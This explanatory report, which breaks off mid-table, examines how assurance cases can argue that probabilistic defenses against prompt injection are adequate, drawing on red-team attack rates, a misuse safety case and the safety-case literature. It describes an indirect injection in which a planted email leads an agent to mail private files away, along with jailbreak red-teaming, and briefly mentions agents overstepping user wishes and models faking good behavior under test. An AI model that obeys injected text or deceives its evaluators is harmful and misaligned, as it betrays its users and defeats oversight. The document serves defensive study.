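# Assurance cases for probabilistic defenses against prompt injection

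## What are injected instructions, and how do agents defend against them?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, in which somebody gets the model to follow instructions that its user or operator did not authorize. It became a serious security problem when companies connected models to email accounts, file stores and web browsers, because a hijacked model could then act as well as write. Developers have several defenses, most of which work most of the time. Anyone who relies on such a defense needs an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Safety engineers call such an argument an assurance case when it is structured and backed by evidence.

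### One stream of text

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, which are functions such as "search the inbox" or "send a message" that ordinary software runs when the model's output calls for them. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe the arrangement as a loop. The user states a task, and the model reads it and produces either a reply or a tool call. After a tool call, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model has read so far. The model then reads all of that text again and produces the next step. In their example, a user asks an agent to find every recent email about an event, summarize them and save the summary to a file. This takes a search, some retrieval and a write to disk, and nobody lays out those steps in advance.

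The model receives all of this as one stream of text. When a user asks for a summary of a web page, the software joins the page's text to the user's request and gives the model the combination (Microsoft, 2025). Developers add markers to show which text came from whom, but the markers are in the same stream, and a model follows them only because of its training. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) points out that a model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far, without inherently distinguishing data from instructions. It concludes that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately, but a language model has no second channel that would allow this.

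Developers also can't train a model to ignore every instruction in a document, because an agent has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool. An agent summarizing a bug report may find that the bug depends on another one, and a good agent reads that report too. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish this from an attack by where the text came from and how far it changes the task, but current agents have poor means of checking where an instruction came from.

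Security researchers usually distinguish direct from indirect prompt injection. In the direct form, the attacker is the user, who types something meant to override the operator's rules. In the indirect form, the instructions sit in content the agent reads, such as a web page, a shared document or an email, and the user is the victim. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) treats both as one problem, but in published results the indirect form has been harder to stop. OpenAI attacked its model GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find such attacks. About 0.05% of the direct attacks succeeded, compared with 3.77% of the indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

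An email assistant might have tools to read its user's inbox, open the user's private files and send mail. The last two are sensitive tools, meaning tools that can read private data, send data out, spend money or change things irreversibly. A stranger emails the user a request, in text the user may never notice, to forward the private files to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant calls the inbox tool, and the stranger's message enters the assistant's input as part of the result. If the attack works, the assistant then makes one call to open the files and another to mail them out. Both calls are well formed and run with the user's own permissions, so neither the file store nor the mail server stops them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 describes a similar case and notes that the attacker need not pick a target,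 since one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarizes it.

### What the defenses do

Microsoft sorts defenses into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed but may miss some instances, and deterministic ones, which guarantee by design that a particular attack fails even if the model misbehaves. Adversarial training, prompt injection probes and classifiers on outgoing tool calls are all probabilistic. They can be called "learned defenses" because their behavior comes from training. Rules in ordinary code are deterministic. User confirmation can be either, depending on what triggers it.

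In adversarial training, developers generate attacks, expose the model to them during training, and reinforce continuing with the user's task. OpenAI does this with GPT-Red, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for its successor. That is a large drop, though OpenAI measured it with the same family of attacker that it used in training. Developers also try to harden models without retraining them. Microsoft, for instance, marks outside text distinctively and tells the model not to obey anything inside the marks, but this still relies on the model following that instruction.

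A prompt injection probe inspects incoming content before the model acts on it. In the email case, it runs after the inbox tool returns the stranger's message and before the model produces its next step. The response to a detection varies by system. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the probe attaches a warning and the model still receives the content, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. An application that uses Microsoft's Prompt Shields has to block the prompt or take some other defensive step.

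The classifier on outgoing tool calls checks what the agent is about to do. Anthropic's version is a second language model that reviews risky actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the bare tool calls, but Anthropic strips out the tool results and the agent's own prose, so the stranger's email would never reach it. It would receive a request for a summary followed by an attempt to mail private files to an unknown address, which looks wrong whatever the email contained. In Anthropic's tests, the full classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped the user's wishes with no attacker involved. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The fast first stage, used alone, missed only 1.8% of the synthetic leaks but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, which few people would tolerate for long.

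User confirmation requires a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. Microsoft's Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the application prevents it from sending the email until the user approves the text and sends it. OpenAI instead gives its models a written policy on when to pause for approval and trains them to follow it. The two may look alike to the user, but OpenAI's pause is learned behavior, so an attack that hijacks the model may also remove the pause. Both approaches also depend on the user's judgment. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and Anthropic found that Claude Code's users accept 93% of permission prompts. The prompts therefore rarely change what Claude Code does, though this doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the prompts were presumably harmless.

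A deterministic guardrail is ordinary code outside the model that permits or blocks an action by fixed rules. For the email assistant, it might block any message to an address outside the company. The stranger's request then fails even if the model follows it, provided every outgoing message passes through the check. The guarantee covers only what the rule blocks, so an injected message to a colleague would still go through. The rule would also stop legitimate mail to customers. Microsoft used a narrower rule after a security researcher, Johann Rehberger, showed that an injected assistant could leak data through the images in its replies. The company blocked that route in code and left other defenses to deal with the model's susceptibility to injection.

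### Why a learned defense is uncertain

Some of the uncertainty comes from sampling. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and the software draws one of them, so the same inbox and the same request can produce a harmless summary on one run and a leak on the next. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that if a gatekeeper correctly denies access 99% of the time, attackers will use the other 1%. A tester can at least measure this kind of uncertainty by running the same email many times and counting the leaks.

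The other source is worse because nobody can list the inputs on which a learned defense fails. The number of possible emails is astronomical, no specification identifies the dangerous ones, and attackers can use search and optimization to look for them. If a deployer switched the sampling off, the defense would give the same answer to the same email every time, but the deployer would still not know which emails get wrong answers. Ordinary code also has bugs, but an engineer can read a ten-line rule and work out what it blocks.

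A learned defense's failure rate therefore depends on which attacks it faces, and someone chooses those attacks. For example, OpenAI had human testers and GPT-Red attack the same older model, GPT-5.1. The humans found a successful attack in 13% of scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%.

### Three attack success rates

"Attack success rate" covers three different quantities, and published figures are hard to read without knowing which one is meant.

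The per-attempt rate divides successful attempts by all attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses this rate, dividing successes by the total number of queries to the defending model. The per-scenario rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. A scenario combines a task, such as summarizing an inbox, with a harmful goal, such as leaking the files. The third rate is the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts, usually averaged over scenarios.

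Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran its automated attacker Shade against Claude Fable 5.1 in 14 scenarios where the model operates a computer's graphical interface, with 200 attempts at each. Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, in two different scenarios. The success rate is therefore 0.07% per attempt but 14% per scenario, so the choice of measure matters a great deal. For the same model on a separate Gray Swan benchmark of attacks collected in public competitions, Anthropic reports the chance of at least one success within a given number of attempts, which is 0.1% for one attempt, 0.7% for ten and 1.0% for fifteen.

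If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and a reader could convert one form into another. Real attacks do not behave so neatly, as Shade's results on 40 coding scenarios show. Anthropic ran two versions of the attacker against Claude Fable 5.1, again with 200 attempts per scenario:

| Attacker | Probes | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
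|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Shade | Off | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Earlier Shade | On | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade | Off | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade | On | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

With *p* at 9.26% and *k* at 200, the formula implies that at least one attack is almost certain to succeed in every scenario. In nine scenarios, however, all 200 attempts failed. Attacks succeed often in some scenarios and rarely in others, so the success rate per attempt and the success rate over 200 attempts can't be substituted for each other.

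The table also shows how much an attack's success rate depends on the test. Gray Swan trained the stronger Shade attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and the per-attempt rate without probes rose sixfold against nominally the same model on the same scenarios. However, another Anthropic safeguard, a classifier for cybersecurity content, redirected most of the requests in these tests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack by the stronger Shade without probes came through that older model. Rates also vary with the model and the scoring method. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on 19 models working at a command line and found success rates from 3.2% to 41.9%. The average was 19.6% when a language model judged the transcripts and 15.4% when fixed checks looked for evidence of harm.

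### From a test result to a decision about access

Suppose a company must decide whether its email assistant may open private files and send mail. OpenAI has published tests of a similar system, its "dots", which are always-on agents powered by GPT-6 Astra that handle email among other things. In 100 simulated runs, OpenAI delivered 16,600 attack emails written by GPT-Red, mixed in with harmless mail, and none succeeded. In a second test, GPT-Red repeatedly rewrote a single email using feedback from the agent's responses, and none of its 2,638 attempts succeeded.

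The zero rate was measured with one automated attacker, on a certain budget, in a set of simulated inboxes. It doesn't rule out other weaknesses, and human testers working on the same product found some in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and sought confirmation. OpenAI tightened the confirmation policy and launched while still working on known vulnerabilities. It reasoned that exploiting them typically took significant setup and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques.

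Test results can also overstate the risk. Anthropic points out that Shade trains on the same scenarios it is tested on and gets 200 tries at each, while a real attacker usually does not know the target deployment and risks detection with every attempt. A 57% success rate under those conditions therefore does not imply the same rate in an office.

The company's decision depends on the claim that the assistant will leak data rarely enough to be acceptable when it handles the company's own mail, has access to its files, and faces attackers over the coming year. Those attackers will write their own attacks, but more testing can narrow the statistical uncertainty, which analysts express as a confidence bound, only for attacks like the ones in the test.

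## What is an assurance case, and what makes one convincing?

The company in the example has test results from simulated inboxes but has to make a decision about its own inboxes. To base that decision on the tests, it needs reasons to think that they resemble what real attackers will do, that the assistant it deploys is the one that was tested, and that any remaining leaks will be tolerable. Engineers who build reactors and railways have the same problem, because they can't wait for accidents to find out whether a design is safe. They write down the whole argument, with the evidence for each step, and give it to someone else to challenge. When the argument is about safety, they call it a safety case. According to Kelly (2011), its main purpose is to argue that the system is safe enough for a particular setting.

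### Where the method came from

In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that every offshore operator write a safety case and submit it to a regulator. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* explains that fixed rules could not keep up with the technology, and that even similar platforms usually differed in design. Operators therefore had to argue that their own platforms were safe, and the regulator had to challenge that argument. Cullen also kept some fixed rules.

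Britain's nuclear industry already had safety cases by then. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) dates the "structured safety case" to the 1970s, when engineers first had to argue how the design, checks and tests combined to make a system safe. In the 1990s they began to lay this argument out as a tree, with a claim at the top and evidence at the bottom.

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin described much the same structure in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). People defend a claim by offering data. The step from the data to the claim is justified by a general rule, which Toulmin called a warrant. Suppose the data are that no attack email worked in the test, and the claim is that few will work next year. The warrant is that next year's attacks will resemble the ones in the test. People often leave the warrant unstated, and here it is the weakest part of the argument.

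The international standard for assurance cases, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, requires a top-level claim, a systematic argument for it, and the evidence and explicit assumptions on which the argument depends. It prescribes no notation and places no requirements on the quality of the contents, so a case can conform to the standard without being convincing.

### The parts, from the top down

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false. "The assistant is secure" hardly qualifies, because it's unclear what would make it false. The company's top claim might be that, over the coming year, the risk of an injected email making the assistant leak private files is acceptable. The company would still have to define "acceptable", which is a separate problem.

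The context defines what the claim covers, including whose mail the assistant reads, which tools it has and which version of the model it runs on. Assumptions are claims that the company asks the reader to accept without support, such as that its supplier will not change the model. Lee and colleagues point out that suppliers can update models without notice, so this assumption may stop being true before anyone at the company finds out.

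Hardly any evidence directly addresses a top claim this broad, so the author divides it into subclaims. Files could leak through emails the assistant sends or, as Rehberger showed with Microsoft's assistant, through images in its replies. The company could make one subclaim about each route.

The argument is the reasoning that connects the subclaims to the parent claim above them. Dividing a claim into subclaims is called "decomposition", and it needs a side-claim, which states the condition under which the subclaims together establish the parent claim. In this case the condition is that files have no other way out. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, add that risks may be acceptable individually but not together. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, want every step to be deductive, meaning that the parent claim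 must be true if the subclaims and the side-claim are. If the subclaims only "strongly suggest" the parent claim, they argue, either the step is fallacious or a subclaim is missing.

Evidence comes at the bottom of the case and supports the claims above it in two steps. First, a test report directly supports only a claim about what was measured, such as that none of the attack emails in the test worked. The second step, a "substitution", goes from that claim to the more useful one that injected emails will rarely work on the company's own assistant. The side-claim for this step, which is again the warrant, is that the test emails represent the real ones.

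Engineers usually draw the result in one of two notations, Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE) or Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The fragment looks like this in each:

| What the company writes | In CAE | In GSN |
|---|---|---|
| The risk that an injected email makes the assistant leak private files is acceptable | Claim | Goal |
| The assistant handles this company's mail and runs on the model version that the company tested | Wording of the claim, or a side-claim | Context |
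| Consider each route by which files could leave | Argument | Strategy |
| Sent mail and images in replies are the only routes, and their combined risk is acceptable | Side-claim | Assumption |
| Injected emails rarely make the assistant mail files out | Claim | Goal |
| Report of the attack tests | Evidence | Solution |
| Replies never load images from outside | Claim | Goal |
| Source code of the reply window, with its test results | Evidence | Solution |

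GSN has six kinds of box and two kinds of arrow, one for "supported by" and one for "in context of". CAE has three main components, and Goemans and colleagues chose it because newcomers find it easier to read. The choice of notation matters less than whether the fourth row is included, because without it both subclaims may be true and the top claim false.

### How much the evidence weighs

Evidence that fits a claim may fit its opposite equally well. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask how likely the evidence *e* would be if the claim *c* were true, and how likely if it were false. One measure they give, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

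[P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)] / [P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)].

The measure is positive for strong evidence, close to zero for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose the company thinks a safe assistant would have a 90% chance of passing its attack test, and an unsafe one 80% because the attacks are easy. The measure is then about 0.06, so passing is very weak evidence that the assistant is safe. If a harder test reduced only the unsafe assistant's chance of passing, to 10%, the measure would be 0.8. These numbers are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against calculating any. They want the author of the assurance case to consider how an unsafe system would have done.

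The same habit exposes loose wording. Almost any system will eventually pass *N* tests if nobody counts its failures, so "the system passed *N* tests" is weak evidence of reliability. Bloomfield and Rushby replace it with "*N* successive failure-free demands and no other failures".

Readers should be suspicious of an assurance case that ends in a single confidence percentage for its top claim. If every step is deductive, one simple way to compute that figure is to multiply the confidence in the claims at the bottom, so ten claims at 95% each give about 60% at the top. A more cautious method adds up the doubts and gives 50%. Both methods have the odd property that deleting a branch of the argument raises the figure, as Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge. They use such numbers only to compare arguments or parts of arguments. They also report that Graydon and Holloway tested 12 proposals for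 quantifying confidence by altering the inventors' own examples, and got implausible results from all 12.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason why some part of the case might be wrong. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types by their target:

- A rebutting defeater gives a reason why a claim may be false. For example, a tester has already made the assistant leak a file.
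- An undermining defeater gives a reason why the evidence may be unreliable. For example, the scoring program counted attachments and ignored text pasted into the message.
- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence and finds a gap in the inference. For example, all the test emails came from one automated attacker, so the result may not extend to others.

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's version of the method, records these objections in the case itself. Suppose a colleague points out that the assistant can also send calendar invitations, which might carry text to an outsider. This challenges the side-claim that mail and images are the only routes. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes a graphical tool in which the colleague would add a red node pointing at the side-claim. The tool then marks the side-claim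 "unsupported", and the mark spreads upward to the top claim. It doesn't mark the top claim false, because leaks through invitations might be too rare to matter.

Someone then has to investigate. If the objection is correct, the defeater is "sustained", and the company has to change the argument or the assistant, perhaps by removing the calendar tool. If the calendar tool accepts only colleagues' addresses, the company can refute the first defeater with a second, which restores the original claim. Either way, the company can keep the exchange in the file, where a later reviewer with the same worry can find it.

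The company may also accept the objection as a residual doubt. To do so, it must show that the chance of having misjudged the doubt, combined with the worst that could follow, falls below a threshold of concern. Bloomfield and Rushby rate such risks by severity. The company must eliminate or mitigate "significant" risks, which are above the threshold. A "minor" risk is tolerable alone but might not be in quantity (they suggest that 10 might be fine and 100 not). Minor risks are "manageable" if their number and total severity stay below the threshold, and trivial risks are "negligible" if they stay below it even in large numbers. Only manageable and negligible risks may remain.

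According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a case is incomplete until its authors have dismissed or accepted every potential defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby take their standard, "indefeasibility", from epistemology. It requires a case's authors to be confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision. The standard is demanding, and it depends on how hard critics looked, since a case may have no open defeaters simply because they missed some.

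### When is a risk low enough?

British safety law has a widely used standard for how much risk is acceptable. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to ensure safety "so far as is reasonably practicable". Wilkinson recounts that courts had already been interpreting this phrase for years in compensation cases. In a 1949 ruling on a mining death, the Court of Appeal explained that an employer may decline a precaution only when its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, a test that favors taking the precaution. Regulators later developed the phrase into the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

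The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's safety regulator, applies ALARP to risks between two limits. For workers, it has treated a risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 a year as the most that anyone should ordinarily tolerate, whatever the benefits. Below about 1 in a million a year, it generally doesn't press for further reductions.

Under this principle, a low attack success rate isn't sufficient for the email assistant if an easy precaution would lower the risk further. The company would have to list the measures it has not taken, such as asking the user to approve any message to a new outside address, and explain why the burden of each would far outweigh the leaks it would prevent. That burden includes the user's time and delays to legitimate mail. The company would also have to choose its own outer limits, since the regulator's figures concern deaths, not leaked files. Goemans and colleagues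 treat that choice as a value judgment made outside the case.

### The Nimrod and the problem of writing to a conclusion

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, most probably because fuel reached a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod's makers and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who investigated for the government, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a safety case drawn up with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

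According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and hid the scale of this from its customer. The fatal hazard was one of those left open, and the ministry's project team later rated it "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork.

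Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, attributes this to a general fault in military safety cases. They set out to argue that an aircraft was safe when they should have examined why it might not be, and so became "self-fulfilling prophesies". Haddon-Cave thinks GSN can make this worse because the top goal is that the system is safe, and because a diagram several yards long looks thorough whatever it contains. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shorter, written in-house with the people who fly and repair the aircraft, and renamed "Risk Cases".

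Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects to the method more broadly. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), her papers identify the same problems as Haddon-Cave, including confirmation bias, where people whose job is to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that she gave no source and that the published North Sea data do not support the claim.

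The objection about bias applies with some force to the email assistant, because a company that has already promised the product to customers also picks the attackers, their budget and the scoring method. Those choices can determine the outcome, as the gap between OpenAI's human testers and its automated attacker showed.

### Replies to the criticism

Wilkinson, who worked on Britain's offshore regime in the 1990s, accepts that confirmation bias is a real problem but considers the regulator's challenge the remedy, and complains that Leveson's paper gives too little weight to an effective regulator. In a 2014 exchange on the System Safety Mailing List, Andrew Rae passed on Leveson's suggestion that a safety case can lead the regulator into the same mindset as the people who present it. Peter Ladkin replied by asking why the engineers who approve civil aircraft don't suffer badly from this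 problem. The question is fair, but the Nimrod case also had an independent adviser, and it shows that a reviewer's independence does little good unless the reviewer reads the evidence and can refuse to sign. After the Nimrod review, Britain set up a separate Military Aviation Authority to regulate defense flying, according to DE&S, the defense ministry's procurement and support organization.

Another reply is to include objections in the case itself. Defeaters are objections to individual parts of the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest a "countercase", in which a different team argues that the top claim is false. That team has an easier job because it needs only one strong defeater, but if it works in complete isolation, it may attack points that the original case doesn't depend on. "Eliminative argumentation" goes furthest and makes the whole case an attempt to refute every reason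 the system might be unsafe. Engineers have applied it to the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. These techniques reduce the influence of an author's bias, but someone still has to decide when an objection has been answered. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the practical handling of defeaters needs more evaluation.

There is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work. The main study that Wilkinson cites is a 2003 literature review of Britain's offshore regime by the consultancy Vectra. It found good support for the view that the regulations improved how companies identify and control hazards, and some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. Views on safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. However, Vectra reviewed perceived benefits, and it is hard to measure how many accidents safety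 cases prevent because major disasters are rare and have many causes. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a case free of confirmation bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins take the criticism about bias seriously but reject some others, such as the claim that engineers only ever write cases at the end of development. They add that the same question about effectiveness applies to every safety activity and is still unanswered for most of them.

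On this evidence, writing an assurance case probably helps an organization find its hazards. That is a good reason to write one, but a finished case doesn't prove that the system is safe.

### When the hazard is an attacker

Safety engineers can estimate how often an accident, such as leaking fuel igniting on a hot pipe, will happen from how often its causes occur, because nobody is deliberately bringing those causes together. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss one kind of case, from the nuclear industry, that relies on random tests drawn from the "operational profile", the mix of demands that the system will face in use. An attacker has no reason to follow that profile. Once somebody has found an input that works, attackers can send it every morning, even if it would turn up only once in a billion ordinary emails.

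This also makes residual doubts harder to accept. A company can tolerate ten minor doubts about an aircraft if their combined probability is low. For the email assistant, that probability depends on whether someone finds a weakness and wants to use it, and each weakness gives an attacker another thing to try. Bloomfield and Rushby note that an attacker needs to find only one vulnerability, while the defender has to guard against all of them.

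Attackers weaken side-claims about completeness the most. An engineer can support "we have identified all the hazards" by carefully applying an accepted method of hazard analysis, but "we have identified all the attacks" has much weaker support because attackers keep inventing new ones. A newly published attack can make the case out of date even if the system hasn't changed. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends having a way to add newly discovered threats to a case after deployment, and investigating the most significant defeaters first.

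Security evaluators deal with part of this by specifying the attacker. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, they rate an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, access and equipment it needs, and their verdict covers attackers up to a certain rating. The email company could similarly limit its claim to, say, outsiders who can send any number of emails but never see how the assistant responds. Readers can then argue about whether real attackers are like that, which is more useful than arguing about whether the assistant is "secure".

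Even so, the method has had trouble with systems of this kind. Bloomfield and Rushby, who are among its main advocates, wrote in 2020 that they had seen assurance cases "floundering" on machine learning and on applications with a security focus. Lee and colleagues explain the trouble with machine learning. Classical cases rely on components that engineers understand and that give the same output for the same input, but developers discover what a language model can do, and how vulnerable it is to prompt injection, only by testing it after training. A case for the email assistant therefore has to rely on attack tests for much of the evidence that an aircraft engineer would get from the design.

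## How have safety cases been written for AI safeguards that sometimes fail?

The most detailed published safety case built on attack tests concerns misuse, where the person using the AI system wants to do harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm, for instance by writing a computer virus. Because the developer can't claim that the assistant lacks this ability, the developer argues that getting past the safeguards takes so long that most would-be attackers give up. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which collaborated on the work, describes it as one possible way to write such a case.

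### Measuring the effort of evasion

The top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards in place, does not raise expected large-scale harm above a threshold *T*. Expected harm is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability, so a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths counts as ten deaths. The developer argues that the assistant could raise the risk that much only by helping novices along one route, such as virus writing. The developer also argues that the safeguards will stay in place. The developer's main task is to show that the risk from that route stays below *T*.

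A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt only counts if it lasts more than two weeks. The developer has trained the assistant to refuse harmful requests, and classifiers check its inputs and outputs. The developer also checks users' identities, bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests, and pays for reports of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer a request it should refuse. Every 24 hours, it retrains the assistant and the classifiers on newly found jailbreaks.

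To test the safeguards, experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the route, in the proportions a real attacker would need. They keep the requests from the team that builds the safeguards so that the team can't tune its work to the test. A red team, people paid to defeat the safeguards, then tries to get useful answers to the requests, taking them in any order and wording them however they like. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant without safeguards). This produces a curve for each red teamer showing how many requests they had fulfilled after a given amount of time.

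The safety case describes the red team's incentives in detail. The developer pays contractors a wage plus a bonus for success, and pays outside participants only for success. None of them owns shares in the developer, because a shareholder would gain from a launch. The developer drops contractors who do much worse than the others, partly to keep the rest from getting bored.

In the main test, the developer tells its red team when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time, because real bans would make the team spend time opening new accounts and find fewer jailbreaks. A second red team estimates how large the penalty should be by trying to get around the identity checks. Experts then adjust the estimate for illegal methods that the second team can't use, such as, presumably, buying a stolen identity.

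Finally, the developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the hours tested to estimate *E*(*r*), the time it takes to evade the safeguards for *r* requests. Clymer and colleagues admit that this extrapolation is difficult. They prefer to test continuously, so that the trend line never has to extend far past the data.

### From effort to risk

The developer then converts time into harm. Expected harm per year is

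*R* = *a* · *D* · ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how long novices are willing to keep trying, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. The developer calculates *R* for a world with the safeguarded assistant and for a world without any assistant. The difference, called "uplift", is what the developer compares with *T*.

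The red team's results enter through *p*(*t*). If a novice with an unguarded assistant would make *Q* requests a day, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards, the same progress takes *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days:

*p*<sub>guarded</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>unguarded</sub>(*r*/*Q*).

As an invented example, suppose a novice needs 60 answers and makes two requests a day. This takes 30 days without safeguards, and evading the safeguards adds 45 days, for a total of 75. Suppose also that 20 people try each year, that ten of them would persist for 30 days but only one for 75, and that one in ten of those who finish succeeds. A safety case could then rest on the safeguards reducing expected successes from one a year to one every ten years, even though anyone who persisted long enough would get past them.

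### When the safeguards weaken

After launch, many more people look for jailbreaks, and some of them share what they find. The developer in the example commits to three policies. It launches only if estimated risk is below *T*. It keeps the red team working after launch, with permission to search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets. If risk is forecast to rise above *T*, it improves the safeguards within a month or restricts access to the assistant.

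Clymer and colleagues check whether a month is fast enough by simulating the worst case, in which somebody releases a jailbreak that defeats the safeguards on every request. Novices partway through an attempt then continue as fast as they would without safeguards. In the example run, risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a month was enough. That margin depends on the chosen parameters, though, and Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary.

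### The assumptions that matter most

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the risk formula. They say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any errors overstate the risk. One assumption is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. If it also led more people to try, *a* would rise and the formula would not account for the increase. Another is that novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, but they might instead look for an easier way around the safeguards.

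Outside the formula, the safety case depends heavily on the set of requests. If a real attacker could succeed with easier questions, the curves measure the wrong thing. The red team must also be at least as capable as the novices, which the developer can support with facts about hiring and pay. The evidence for the request set and for the formula's assumptions and parameters is mostly expert judgment. Good data on how long would-be attackers persist seems hard to get.

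The developer must also show that the assistant behaves in tests as it will in use. Part of the evidence is a judgment that the language models of early 2025 did not seem able to fake good behavior reliably enough to pass safety testing. A developer would have to make that judgment again for each new model.

The paper describes its formula as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Conservative choices help, but too many would produce false alarms and burden developers unnecessarily.

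### A case built around successful attacks

In *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024) assume that some attacks will succeed, so the strength of a case depends on how well the system deals with them. They write mainly for companies that build applications on somebody else's model and must comply with the EU's AI Act, which includes duties to protect against attacks and report serious incidents.

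They place safeguards in five layers: the interface, checks on input, the model itself, checks on output, and what happens to the output downstream. A sixth layer, "reasoning and reporting", is for overseeing the rest, and includes monitoring, incident reports, updates to the safeguards, and the assurance case. For the email assistant, a prompt injection probe would be an input check, adversarial training would belong to the model layer, and user confirmation would be an output check. The interface layer, with its access controls and limits on message length, would do little, because the stranger who sends the email never uses the interface.

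The paper sketches two cases. One covers an application that translates code between programming languages, where tests can check whether the translated program works and scan it for known flaws. The other covers ordinary language, with filters that flag or reword suspicious input. Both diagrams include defeaters, which are counterclaims about attacks that the safeguards may miss. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues suggest that harmful output may be easier to catch in code, which is more predictable than prose. An agent's tool calls fall between the two, since software can easily check the address on an outgoing message but not whether the user would have wanted it sent.

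This approach suits prompt injection in one respect, because the argument changes whenever somebody finds a new attack. *OntoGSN* (2025) further supports this upkeep with a way to store and manage such diagrams in a database. However, the 2024 paper reports no measured failure rates, so its two cases show how to organize an argument but not how much risk would remain.

### Types of claim, argument and evidence

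Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and sorted the parts of AI safety cases into types. Their claim types look like this when applied to the email assistant:

| Type of claim | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
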